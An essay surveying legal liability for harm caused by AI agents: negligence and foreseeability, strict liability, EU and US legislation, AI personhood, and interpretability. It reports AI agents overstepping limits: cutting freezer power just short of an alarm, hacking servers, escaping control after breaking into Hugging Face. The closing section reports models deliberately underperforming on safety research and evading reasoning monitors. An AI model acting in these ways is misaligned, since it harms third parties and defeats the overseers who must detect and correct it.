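The taskforce's conclusion has an exception for acts of an unforeseeable kind, but whether an act falls within it depends heavily on how the kind is described, as *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) shows. Workmen had left paraffin lamps around an unattended manhole. A lamp fell in and caused an explosion that severely burned a boy. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords allowed his claim because it was foreseeable that a child might be burned by a paraffin lamp.

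In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker knocked a cover into a bath of extremely hot liquid. A chemical reaction that nobody had known about made the liquid erupt and burn another man. The Court of Appeal rejected the injured man's claim. Burns from a splash were foreseeable, but the court considered an eruption a different kind of accident.

The drug company would cite *Hughes* and argue that anyone who lets an agent switch off circuits can foresee that it may cut the power to something that has to stay cold. The park company would cite *Doughty* and argue that an agent that repeatedly ends its power cuts two minutes before the alarm would sound is different from an ordinary power cut. The drug company has the better argument, since the alarm was installed because power cuts spoil medicines. But a court could have accepted this and still found no breach if it had asked earlier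 whether a reasonable programmer would have predicted the 28-minute pattern.

The elderly tenants who moved out because of the drilling would find it harder to describe their loss as a familiar kind of accident, unless the judge described the harm as broadly as Himmelreich does.

Even if the drug company wins, it may not recover the full $20 million. A court can reduce the damages if the claimant's own carelessness contributed to the loss. For example, the drug company might have received temperature readings on the Saturday and ignored them. If the judge attributed a quarter of the loss to this, the company would get $15 million.

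### When everyone took reasonable care

Now suppose the park company had fitted the locks and tested the agent thoroughly, but the medicines spoiled anyway, in a way nobody could have anticipated. The drug company could not recover its loss in negligence. Freshfields quotes the taskforce's admission that in the absence of fault "the risk of harm lies where it falls", meaning the victim bears it. There are exceptions, such as strict liability for defective products, but in England this generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product.

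The drug company would have been better off if a human had made the mistake. Suppose an electrician employed by the park company had carelessly cut the power. Her employer would have been vicariously liable, meaning it would have had to pay for her wrong even if it had chosen and supervised her well. The taskforce holds that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because only a person can commit the wrong the employer pays for. A company that replaces its electrician with an AI agent may therefore have less to pay, even if the agent makes the same mistakes just as often.

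Some victims have better protection because the defendant owes them a non-delegable duty. Hospitals owe this duty to their patients, and employers owe it to their staff. If an NHS trust uses a company's diagnostic tool and a fault in it harms a patient, the trust may have to pay even if it took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. It can then try to recover some of the money from the developer. But the park company has no such relationship with the drug company.

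According to New Law Journal, the Medical Protection Society warns that existing law could leave clinicians with all the legal responsibility when a defective AI system harms a patient, while developers are likely to escape it.

According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce also concedes that when agents are highly autonomous, or when several interact, courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable unless the law of negligence and related wrongs develops further. The claim that existing law is adequate therefore depends partly on how judges will extend it.

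### Herbosch against treating AI as exceptional

Some legal scholars think these difficulties call for special rules for AI. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, attributes this view to "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive. He accepts that AI systems act in ways their developers and deployers do not fully determine, but argues that for the purposes of liability they mostly resemble traditional products.

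Herbosch's clearest example is causation. When a patient dies after a doctor's mistake, it may be uncertain whether the right treatment would have saved her. Courts have long had to decide such cases, and Herbosch thinks they can use similar solutions for AI.

In some ways, the comparison supports his argument more strongly than he needs. Engineers may be able to rerun an agent from a saved state, whereas nobody can treat the same patient a thousand times to see how often she recovers. However, doctors usually have records of many patients with the same disease, while an agent may do something no agent has done before. Rerunning it also requires a saved state and a record of its inputs, and the developer may have kept neither.

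Herbosch argues for small changes to the law, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. He also says that AI systems can be harder to deal with than other products, because some are unusually complex and opaque and some bring large benefits to people who do not pay for them.

Making developers pay for all the harm their AI systems do can discourage useful systems, because developers may collect only part of the benefit. Suppose a system does $10 million worth of good and $4 million worth of harm, and its developer earns $3 million from it after costs other than the harm. If the developer has to pay for all the harm, it loses $1 million and will not release the system, although society would have been $6 million better off with it. But if the developer does not pay, the victims bear the losses from a system that benefits everyone else.

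### Attributing an agent's conduct to people

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, defend existing law with a different argument. They observe that AI systems negotiate, plan and adapt, and that often no human intended the particular act that has legal consequences. They reject both the view that a machine's apparent purposes are irrelevant because it has no mind and the view that machines have become so independent that they should be legal persons.

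Those who hold this view argue that the law has never treated intention as simply a fact about someone's mind. In the Virginia case *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), Zehmer had signed an agreement to sell his farm and later claimed that he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and behaviour would have led a reasonable person to think he was serious. American statutes also recognise contracts made by "electronic agents" without human review. The decision to use an electronic agent for such transactions supplies the necessary intention. A hospital whose electronic agent orders gloves is therefore bound by the order even if no employee knew about it.

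Gervais and Nay propose extending this method. They separate an AI system's legal status from the question of who should be treated as having done what it does. A court can decide who that is without giving the system any rights, duties or property. The doctrines they want to use include the law of agency, which often binds people to acts of their representatives that they neither foresaw nor wanted, and *respondeat superior*, the American name for an employer's liability for its employees.

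They disagree here with the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which denies that vicarious liability can apply to an AI system. If a court accepted their approach in the business park case, the drug company might not have to prove that the managers were careless. It could argue instead that the agent was doing the park company's work and acted as no careful employee would have. Their proposal would help victims in some cases where the taskforce's view leaves them to bear the loss.

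But an employer is usually liable because its employee has committed a wrong, for which the victim could also sue the employee. An AI agent owes nobody a duty and cannot commit a wrong in this sense. A court would have to ask what a careful employee would have done in the agent's place and then hold the employer to that standard. This would be a new rule, though a fairly small step from existing law.

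In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him that he could apply within 90 days of buying his ticket. In fact, the airline did not give the reduction after the journey, and it refused him a refund. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the suggestion remarkable.

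The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts. The case was also easy, because it is foreseeable that a chatbot that answers questions about fares can give a wrong answer.

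HSF Kramer reports that the taskforce does not assume an English court would agree with *Moffatt*. The taskforce thinks a business is more likely to be liable if it presents the chatbot as its authorised representative.

### A divided verdict and a barred defence

A jury in Florida had to decide how to divide responsibility between a driver and the maker of his car. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on when he dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She was killed and he was seriously injured.

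In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million as punishment. Tesla blamed McGee and said it would appeal.

The verdict shows that a manufacturer can be liable even when the user was careless, and that juries are willing to assign percentages of responsibility when people and software both contributed to an accident. It provides less support for the view that existing law can deal with autonomous machines, because McGee was supposed to be watching the road and admitted that he had not been. The jury did not have to decide who should pay when nobody was supposed to be watching and nobody had been careless.

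Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff.

The law leaves every other defence available. A defendant can still present evidence that its conduct did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was partly at fault. The law also does not create a new right to compensation or lower the standard of proof, so a plaintiff who sues for negligence still has to prove negligence.

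Under this law, the park company could not defend itself by saying that the agent had switched off the freezers on its own. But it could argue that the freezers were faulty and would have failed anyway, that nobody could have foreseen the 28-minute pattern, or that the cold store should have checked the temperature. The argument about foreseeability is close to the barred defence, since the pattern was hard to foresee largely because the agent chose it. Judges will have to decide when evidence about foreseeability amounts to that defence. The landlord could not blame his agent either, but his tenants would still have to prove that he had been careless.

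## The view that the law needs new rules or a new kind of legal person

If a landlord's AI agent used building work to drive out four elderly tenants, and a judge decided that nobody could have foreseen this, the tenants would have to pay for their own moves. Some lawyers expect such results to become common as AI agents do more work, and want legislators to change the rules instead of leaving judges to stretch them. They argue that existing law requires proof that nobody may be able to provide. A victim may have to show that this kind of harm was foreseeable, or that a particular defect caused it, and a prosecutor usually has to show that somebody meant to commit the crime.

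### Harm of a kind nobody foresaw

Ryan Calo, an American law professor, made an early version of this argument in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015). He pointed out that people value some robots for their emergent behaviour, meaning useful actions that nobody programmed in detail. Because negligence depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm, Calo worried that emergent behaviour would produce victims but no one who was legally at fault.

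In a later article he imagined a hybrid car that learns to save fuel. It learns that it is most efficient when it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its petrol engine in the garage overnight, and the fumes kill the family in the house. Its designers had prepared for collisions but had not considered that a parked car might kill anyone.

A judge could still decide in the family's favour by describing the harm broadly, as death from an engine running in a closed garage, which people have long known to be a danger. The House of Lords did something similar for the boy burned by the paraffin lamp. But the result depends on which description the judge prefers, and the family cannot know that when they decide whether to pay for a lawsuit.

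Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) gives the example of C-Path, a program that examined images of breast cancer. It found that the tissue around the cancer cells predicted a patient's survival better than the cells themselves, which pathologists had not expected. Designers who want a system to make such discoveries cannot list them beforehand. Scherer thought courts might treat what a system learns after leaving its designer as a superseding cause, a later event that frees the designer from liability. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce now expects English judges to be reluctant to do this.

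Scherer proposed a public agency that would certify AI systems as safe. People harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence, but the makers and sellers of an uncertified system would have to pay for the harm it caused regardless of fault.

*Acting with AI* (2026) would instead sort cases by how the user and the agent worked together. If the user treated the agent purely as a tool, the ordinary rules about defects and warnings would apply. If the user and the agent planned the work together, a court would use the test for independent contractors, which depends on how much control the client had. The paper separates both situations from "autonomous drift". The agent that spoiled the medicines in the cold store seems closest to drift, because the park company gave it a goal and a warning about alarms but had no part in planning the 28-minute power cuts.

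### Faults nobody can find

William Greenman's experts could examine his lathe and point to inadequate screws. Suppose that a diabetic woman dies after an insulin pump controlled by a neural network gives her far too much insulin. An expert who examines the pump's software finds millions of numbers, none of which is recognizable as a defect. The manufacturer has the training data, the test results and perhaps a record of what the pump's sensors measured that night, but the woman's family has none of these.

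Even if the manufacturer hands over enough records for experts to rerun the system, the experts' fees can exceed the value of the claim. American families usually cannot recover these fees, so a family certain to win $60,000 would still lose money by suing if the experts charged $80,000.

Herbosch's reply that courts have always had to decide uncertain medical cases is only partly convincing here. Judges can handle cases where the relevant knowledge is missing, but in the pump case the defendant may have it.

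### Crimes nobody intended

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. US hacking law, for example, generally requires intentional or knowing conduct. As the law firm Dickinson Wright explains in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), this requirement fits AI agents badly. An agent may break into a server because that is the quickest way to finish its task, without the knowledge of the company running it.

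An AI agent cannot be a defendant under present law, so a prosecutor has to find a guilty human or company behind it. *Law-Following AI* observes that even laws protecting animals work by imposing duties on humans.

In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot that he intended to kill the Queen. The chatbot called this "very wise" and, when he had doubts, assured him that he could do it. Police arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out that a human who had said the same things as the chatbot would probably have been guilty as an accessory. In an earlier English case, the court thought a husband would give enough encouragement if he answered "oh goody" on hearing that somebody intended to kill his wife. But the law could still convict Chail, because he himself had the intention.

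The criminal law may have nobody to convict if an AI agent recruits people who know nothing of the crime. A website called RentAHuman already lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks. In February 2026, one advertised for somebody to meet its user outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. Suppose a user asks an AI agent for cheap phones, and it arranges for a courier to collect a box of stolen ones. If the courier doesn't know they are stolen, English law normally treats him as an "innocent agent" and convicts the person who sent him. But if the user didn't know either, there is no guilty person behind the courier to convict.

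*The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes new offences to fill the gap. Users and the people whom AI agents hire would be strictly liable for commonly known risks, and knowingly bypassing an agent's safeguards would be an offence requiring intention. Developers would face strict liability offences for harm to the public.

Convicting the courier without fault would be unjust in the same way as convicting the drunk whom police carried into the road. A small fine for failing to check a suspicious parcel would be easier to defend than a conviction for theft. If nobody was culpable, an acquittal is the correct result. The owner of the phones still needs compensation, but civil law can provide that without a theft conviction.

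### Firms that regulators expect to be in control

The same difficulty affects regulators, who set rules for firms before any victim sues. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines the EU's AI Act and British rules for online platforms, data protection and financial services, and finds that they assume a firm can predict the risks of its business, control them and explain any failure. British financial regulation makes this assumption explicit by assigning responsibilities to individual managers.

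A bank might tell an AI agent to reduce unpaid loans without knowing how the agent will do it. The bank may also be unaware of faults in the model, because its suppliers keep them secret or don't know of them, or because the faults appear only when somebody combines the suppliers' parts.

Reed and colleagues are not convinced that comparing the agent to a tool or a human representative solves the problem, because legal responsibility for tools and representatives also depends on what people could foresee and prevent. They would keep the bank primarily responsible but extend regulation to its suppliers, according to what each knew and could prevent. They also want regulators to supervise actively instead of reacting to failures. Their conclusion is more modest than Matthias's, because they accept that regulators can hold firms responsible for autonomous systems. They doubt only that people's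 ability to foresee and control these systems will remain a workable basis for that responsibility.

### Strict liability and its price

Legislators can avoid the question of foresight by making someone liable whether or not they were at fault. Anyone who keeps a tiger, for example, has to pay for its bites, however strong the cage was. If the same rule applied to AI agents, a victim would have to prove only that the agent caused the harm, and the owner could not avoid liability by saying that nobody had expected the agent to act that way.

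Strict liability can also change whether a company uses an agent at all. Suppose the agent at the business park saves its owner $300,000 a year after the cost of every reasonable precaution, but still has a 2% chance each year of spoiling the $20 million worth of medicines in some unforeseeable way. The expected loss is $400,000 a year. Under negligence, the drug company bears that loss, so the owner has no financial reason to switch the agent off, even though it does more harm than good. Under strict liability, the owner would expect to lose $100,000 a year overall and would stop using the agent. If the chance were 1%, the owner would expect to pay $200,000 a year and would keep the agent, since it would still be $100,000 better off.

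The court does not need to know either percentage. The park company has to estimate them, but if it guesses too low, the company itself pays for the mistake.

Strict liability for defective products is more limited. The victim still has to show that the product was defective, which in the United States often means showing that a safer design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Foreseeability therefore still matters, even though the claim nominally doesn't require fault.

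A large developer can pass the cost of liability on to customers, so that everyone who uses the agents pays a little to compensate the few people they harm. A start-up with $1 million can lose no more than that, so liability for $20 million deters it no more than liability for $1 million would. It may take too many risks, or leave the market to larger rivals. Developers may also abandon useful systems, as in the earlier example of a system that did $10 million of good but earned its developer only $3 million.

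Lawmakers also have to choose whether to hold the developer or the deployer liable. The developer can correct a fault for all its customers at once, but the deployer decides whether the agent controls the lights or the freezers. Reed and colleagues object that placing all the liability on one of them makes it responsible for things it could neither know nor control. Supporters of strict liability accept this unfairness because otherwise the loss would fall on a victim who knew and controlled even less.

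### The European Union's new product law

The EU chose strict liability for defective products. Its Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly counts software as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or over the internet. The company that develops an AI system therefore counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

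A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court deciding this must consider how the product may continue to learn after it goes on sale. The directive's preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The maker of Calo's car would therefore struggle to avoid liability by arguing that the car had learned by itself to run the engine at night. The manufacturer can also be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply a safety update, while the product remains under its control.

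The directive makes it easier for the insulin patient's family to prove their claim. If they present enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, although it must protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the pump was defective. It must also presume this if the pump did not meet mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

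If the family has established a defect and deaths like this are typical of such defects, the court presumes that the defect caused the death. If the case remains too complex to prove even after disclosure, the family has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the death, was likely, and the court then presumes that defect or link. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The last rule may help more in some countries than in others. In Germany, a judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true, so showing only that it is likely would be much easier. The rule may change little in Ireland, where civil claimants already need to show only that something is more likely than not.

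Foresight still matters under the directive. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence is stricter than ordinary ignorance because it depends on the best knowledge available anywhere. But a developer might use it for a behaviour that no test could have revealed. Judges will have to reconcile the defence with the preamble's statement about unexpected behaviour, which does not bind them as the articles do.

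The directive also excludes many victims of AI agents. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. So the drug company cannot claim for its medicines, the elderly tenants cannot claim the cost of moving, and a customer whose agent pays the wrong person cannot claim the lost money.

The new rules apply to products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026, and the old rules still cover earlier ones. Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a victim generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. National laws may differ on whether producers can escape liability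 for undiscoverable defects, a defence that Finland and Luxembourg did not allow under the old directive.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped some of the people whom the first leaves out. It covered fault-based claims, including claims against companies that use AI. If a business showed that a deployer had broken a duty of care and that the AI system's output had harmed the business, the court could have presumed that the breach influenced the output, as long as this was probable. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

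In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw this proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Critics had argued that the AI Act and the new product rules were enough, and the Commission was trying to reduce regulation. The withdrawal does not show that the problem of proof had been solved. A business that loses money because of an opaque agent has to rely on the national law that the proposal was meant to supplement.

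### Two bills in the US Congress

In September 2025, US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, a bill similar to the European product law. It would let people sue AI developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises or selling a dangerously defective system. For dangerously defective systems, the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care".

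In the strict claim, the foreseeability test applies to how the system was used, which favours victims. The system must have been unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Letting an agent switch circuits on and off is a foreseeable use, even if nobody could have predicted 28-minute power cuts. Claims about careless design are harder to win, because the victim must normally prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. But the bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not argue that a surprising behaviour was not part of its design.

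A court could also infer a defect that nobody has identified, if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. This would help the insulin patient's family, since people know what faulty pumps do. It would help the victims of a novel accident less, because there would be no earlier accidents of that kind to show what ordinarily causes them.

The bill covers financial losses, which the European directive does not. Deployers would mostly not be liable unless they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. But if the developer was insolvent or out of the court's reach, the deployer would have to pay and then try to recover the money. Developers could not use contracts to limit their liability unreasonably. According to Dickinson Wright, one of the largest developers now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Although the bill refers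 to harm to businesses, its enforcement section mentions only lawsuits by individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general, so it is unclear whether the drug company could sue.

Hawley announced a second bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, with Chris Murphy on 1 October 2026, after OpenAI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face. Under the bill, as described in MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack.

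The rule for developers bases liability on what a human could foresee, rather than on an intention that no human had. A company that has measured its agent's hacking ability cannot plead ignorance merely because it did not know which server the agent would attack. This applies foreseeability of kind to a crime. The rule for operators is less clear in MeriTalk's summary, which attributes recklessness to the agent, although the law does not recognise a machine as having a state of mind. Hawley's own explanation in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* avoids this difficulty, because he says that users should be liable when they deploy agents recklessly.

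Hawley wants AI developers to face the same standards as other manufacturers. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that much of Hawley's party and the White House prefer voluntary commitments instead. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy.

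Neither bill has become law. The AI LEAD Act went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Senators Peter Welch and Angus King also joined as sponsors in March 2026, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first. Democrats will then control both houses, and some want to go further. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. But in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

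### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Product liability works only if the victim can find a producer. Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, has developed a scheme with Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph that also covers agents without a known owner. It borrows from medieval English law, which had different rules for safe dogs, dangerous dogs, foxes and wolves. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* explains that the scheme is based on how dangerous a system is and whether anyone can be held to account for it.

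| | Someone answers for it | No one answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Pomeranian: a city's or airline's chatbot | Fox: an open model that thousands of people have copied and changed |
| **High risk** | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: an agent that earns money and creates more agents |

*Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) compares AI systems to animals. Someone bitten by a Pomeranian can sue its owner, and Weinstock gives Air Canada's chatbot as an example of this kind of AI. A pit bull also has an owner but needs stricter rules. Among wild animals, medieval villagers tolerated foxes but killed wolves.

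Weinstock admits that people find it hard to believe in AI wolves, because a person who creates an agent that creates another agent is still responsible for both. He expects some systems to have thousands of layers of agents, so that nobody can trace the harm to any human's instruction. Other agents may keep running after their task has lost its purpose, like stray dogs.

An agent created through a thousand layers can still have an owner. Somebody started the first layer and somebody supplies the computers, and an investigator may fail to find them only because nobody kept a record. Harvard Magazine compares the wolves to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, but those agents had a well-known owner. They escaped their owner's control, which is a different problem from having no owner.

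The scheme is most useful as a reason to keep agents from becoming wolves. Weinstock wants agents to carry digital collars, which are standard records of their owner, permissions and abilities. A bank's website could refuse an agent without a collar, and a shop could let it browse but not buy. A bill by Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler would similarly have a federal standards agency develop ways of identifying agents and the people behind them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, and an owner with bad intentions would have good reason to forge the collar or leave it off.

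### Compulsory insurance

Finding the owner does not help an injured person much if the owner has no money. Drivers in most countries must buy insurance for this reason, and some lawyers want the same requirement for AI. In Great Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The injured person does not have to find out what went wrong in the software, because the insurer, which has more money and better experts, can then claim against the manufacturer.

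In 2020 the European Parliament proposed that operators of high-risk AI systems be strictly liable and carry insurance, with a limit of €2 million for death or injury. The Commission did not adopt this scheme.

Insurance may be quite cheap for frequent, minor errors. The company with 10,000 agents expects 1,825 harms a year. If each costs $2,000 on average, the total is $3.65 million, or $365 per agent and two cents per task. An insurer would add its costs and profit. It could also charge less for agents with a good record, so a developer would save money by making its agents safer.

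Rare disasters are harder to insure than frequent, independent losses. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and $10,000 from each company roughly covers them. But if all the companies run the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then owe $1 billion in a day. The average annual loss is still $10 million, but an insurer that has collected only that much each year may go bankrupt before it can pay.

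An agent with no owner will probably have no insurance. Harvard Magazine reports that Weinstock suggests covering such cases with industry-funded pools or government-run compensation funds. A fund can pay a victim without anyone having to establish whose agent caused the harm. But if every developer contributes the same amount, careful developers subsidise careless ones, and developers have less reason to be careful than they would under liability.

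### Making the AI system a legal person

The most radical proposal is to let victims sue the AI system itself. The system would need legal personality, which companies already have despite lacking bodies and feelings. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider several ways of dealing with damage caused by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. It also suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause.

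More than 150 experts objected to the idea in an open letter in 2018. They thought it was based on an overestimate of what robots could do and would let manufacturers avoid responsibility. The Parliament itself decided in 2020 that AI systems did not need legal personality.

The philosopher Christian List makes a more careful argument, based on companies, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). A company can pursue goals that differ from those of its members, as when it launches a product that each of its directors would have rejected. List thinks companies and some AI systems are both agents in this sense. He argues that AI systems might therefore qualify as responsible moral agents with limited rights, but they would need to understand the moral significance of a choice and be able to act on that understanding.

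List does not suggest that present systems meet these conditions. He recommends that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if engineers have made them capable of moral agency or somebody has agreed to accept liability. A hospital could take the second option today by naming who will pay for its purchasing agent's mistakes, without making the agent a person.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, rather than asking whether an AI system deserves to be a person. For example, an AI system might have the duty to pay for damage without having the right to vote. All four researchers work for Google DeepMind, which builds AI systems, and one is also at the University of Toronto.

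Leibo and colleagues' main example is an agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, it keeps running for years, and then it harms somebody. It may be unclear who should pay, especially if volunteers around the world wrote its code. Leibo and colleagues compare the agent to a ship. A shipowner may live abroad or hide behind a series of companies, so maritime law allows a court to arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the victims. A court could likewise take an ownerless agent's money or "arrest" its software.

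For this to work, the agent has to be what they call addressable, meaning people can identify it, communicate with it and impose sanctions on it. An official register or a cryptographic identity could give it an address that still works after its owner has gone.

### Empty accounts, shielded owners and pointless punishments

A ship is valuable and can't be copied. But an AI agent may have little money in its account when a claim is made, and its software may be worth nothing if buyers can download the same model for free. Arresting one copy also doesn't stop another from running in a different country.

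Legal personality could also make victims worse off when the agent has an owner. Suppose a trading firm turns each of its agents into a separate legal person, takes out the profits every evening and leaves $50,000 in the agent's account. If the agent causes a loss of $20 million, its victims recover 0.25% of their losses. Shareholders already have this kind of protection, and Weinstock's proposal to "incorporate" untraceable agents would extend it to AI. Courts can sometimes make the owners of a sham company pay, but victims would also have to persuade a court to do so.

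Legislators could require every electronic person to hold enough money or insurance to cover its liabilities. But the money would have to come from the people who set it up, and a law could require those people to have insurance instead. Legal personality adds something only when no such people can be found, and in that case probably nobody has registered the agent or paid its premiums.

Even an agent that pays for its own servers does not clearly need to be a legal person. A court could freeze its account and order the hosting company to switch it off. American courts also hear forfeiture cases against property, such as *United States v. $124,700 in U.S. Currency*, and the money is not considered a legal person. The law's treatment of ships is a precedent for seizing an agent's assets, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent needs rights and duties of its own.

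Another objection is Sparrow's argument that a penalty means nothing to a machine that cannot suffer. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* also finds criminal responsibility for AI agents unsatisfying, mainly on practical grounds. Leibo and colleagues could reply that taking an agent's money compensates the victim and shutting it down prevents further harm, whether or not the agent can suffer. These are good reasons to do both, but neither requires finding the agent guilty.

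Several US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho in 2022 and North Dakota in 2023 excluded AI, animals and inanimate objects from legal personhood, and Utah in 2024 barred its government bodies from granting or recognising it. These laws do not change the liability of human owners and companies. People may also be able to get around them. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law may already allow a person to set up a company, put software in charge of it and then leave, so that the company is the legal person but the software makes all its decisions.

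## How far people can understand, predict and control current AI systems

The argument for a responsibility gap depends on the claim that the people who build and use AI agents often cannot foresee or prevent what the agents do. The case for strict liability is also strongest if this is true. The claim is empirical, and most of the recent evidence comes from two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. The companies are reporting on products they sell, so AISI's results are especially useful where they differ from theirs.

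### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model computes each word through a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, and interpretability researchers try to discover what these represent. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a tool for this, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which measure how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly. According to Bownds's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures how each activation affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. Researchers can use these measurements to list the concepts the model is close to putting into words, whether or not it writes them.

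Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent buys latex-free gloves and writes only that they were the best choice. If the lens showed "allergy" among the concepts active at that moment, the staff would have some evidence that the agent was responding to the patients' needs and not just to the price. To show that the concept influenced the choice, they would have to remove the concept and see whether the agent bought something else.

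Gurnee and colleagues compare these concepts to the "global workspace" in a theory of the brain. According to that theory, a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech and deliberate reasoning, and the rest runs automatically. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader who can describe an image that comes to mind but does not notice her brain adjusting her posture. If the comparison is right, the lens shows only a small part of what a model does.

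Researchers outside Anthropic have begun to check its work. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Anthropic changed its report partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. These efforts are still far from explaining a day's work by an agent.

### Written reasoning that reveals less

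Developers also have a simpler source of information in the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. A monitor, often another AI model, can search this text for signs of misconduct. The text is most useful when the action itself looks innocent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the example of a model that deliberately does badly at safety research. The results look like an honest failure, and only the model's reasoning might reveal that it failed on purpose.

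In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called monitoring a model's written reasoning valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, and reported that monitors had become substantially worse at detecting misconduct from its reasoning. Astra made fewer incriminating statements in its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was better at controlling what its reasoning contained. Its score for this control was 60.9%, up from 16.1%, according to Forkast. Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI cites AISI tests suggesting that the tasks it can do this way may have become about ten times longer.

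OpenAI qualified these findings. It found no sign that Astra could hide its real reasoning inside text about something else, so the danger may be largely limited to misconduct that needs no written reasoning. Astra also evaded monitors mostly in tests where OpenAI had told it to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol. But if monitors miss more violations, a low count is weaker evidence of good behaviour.

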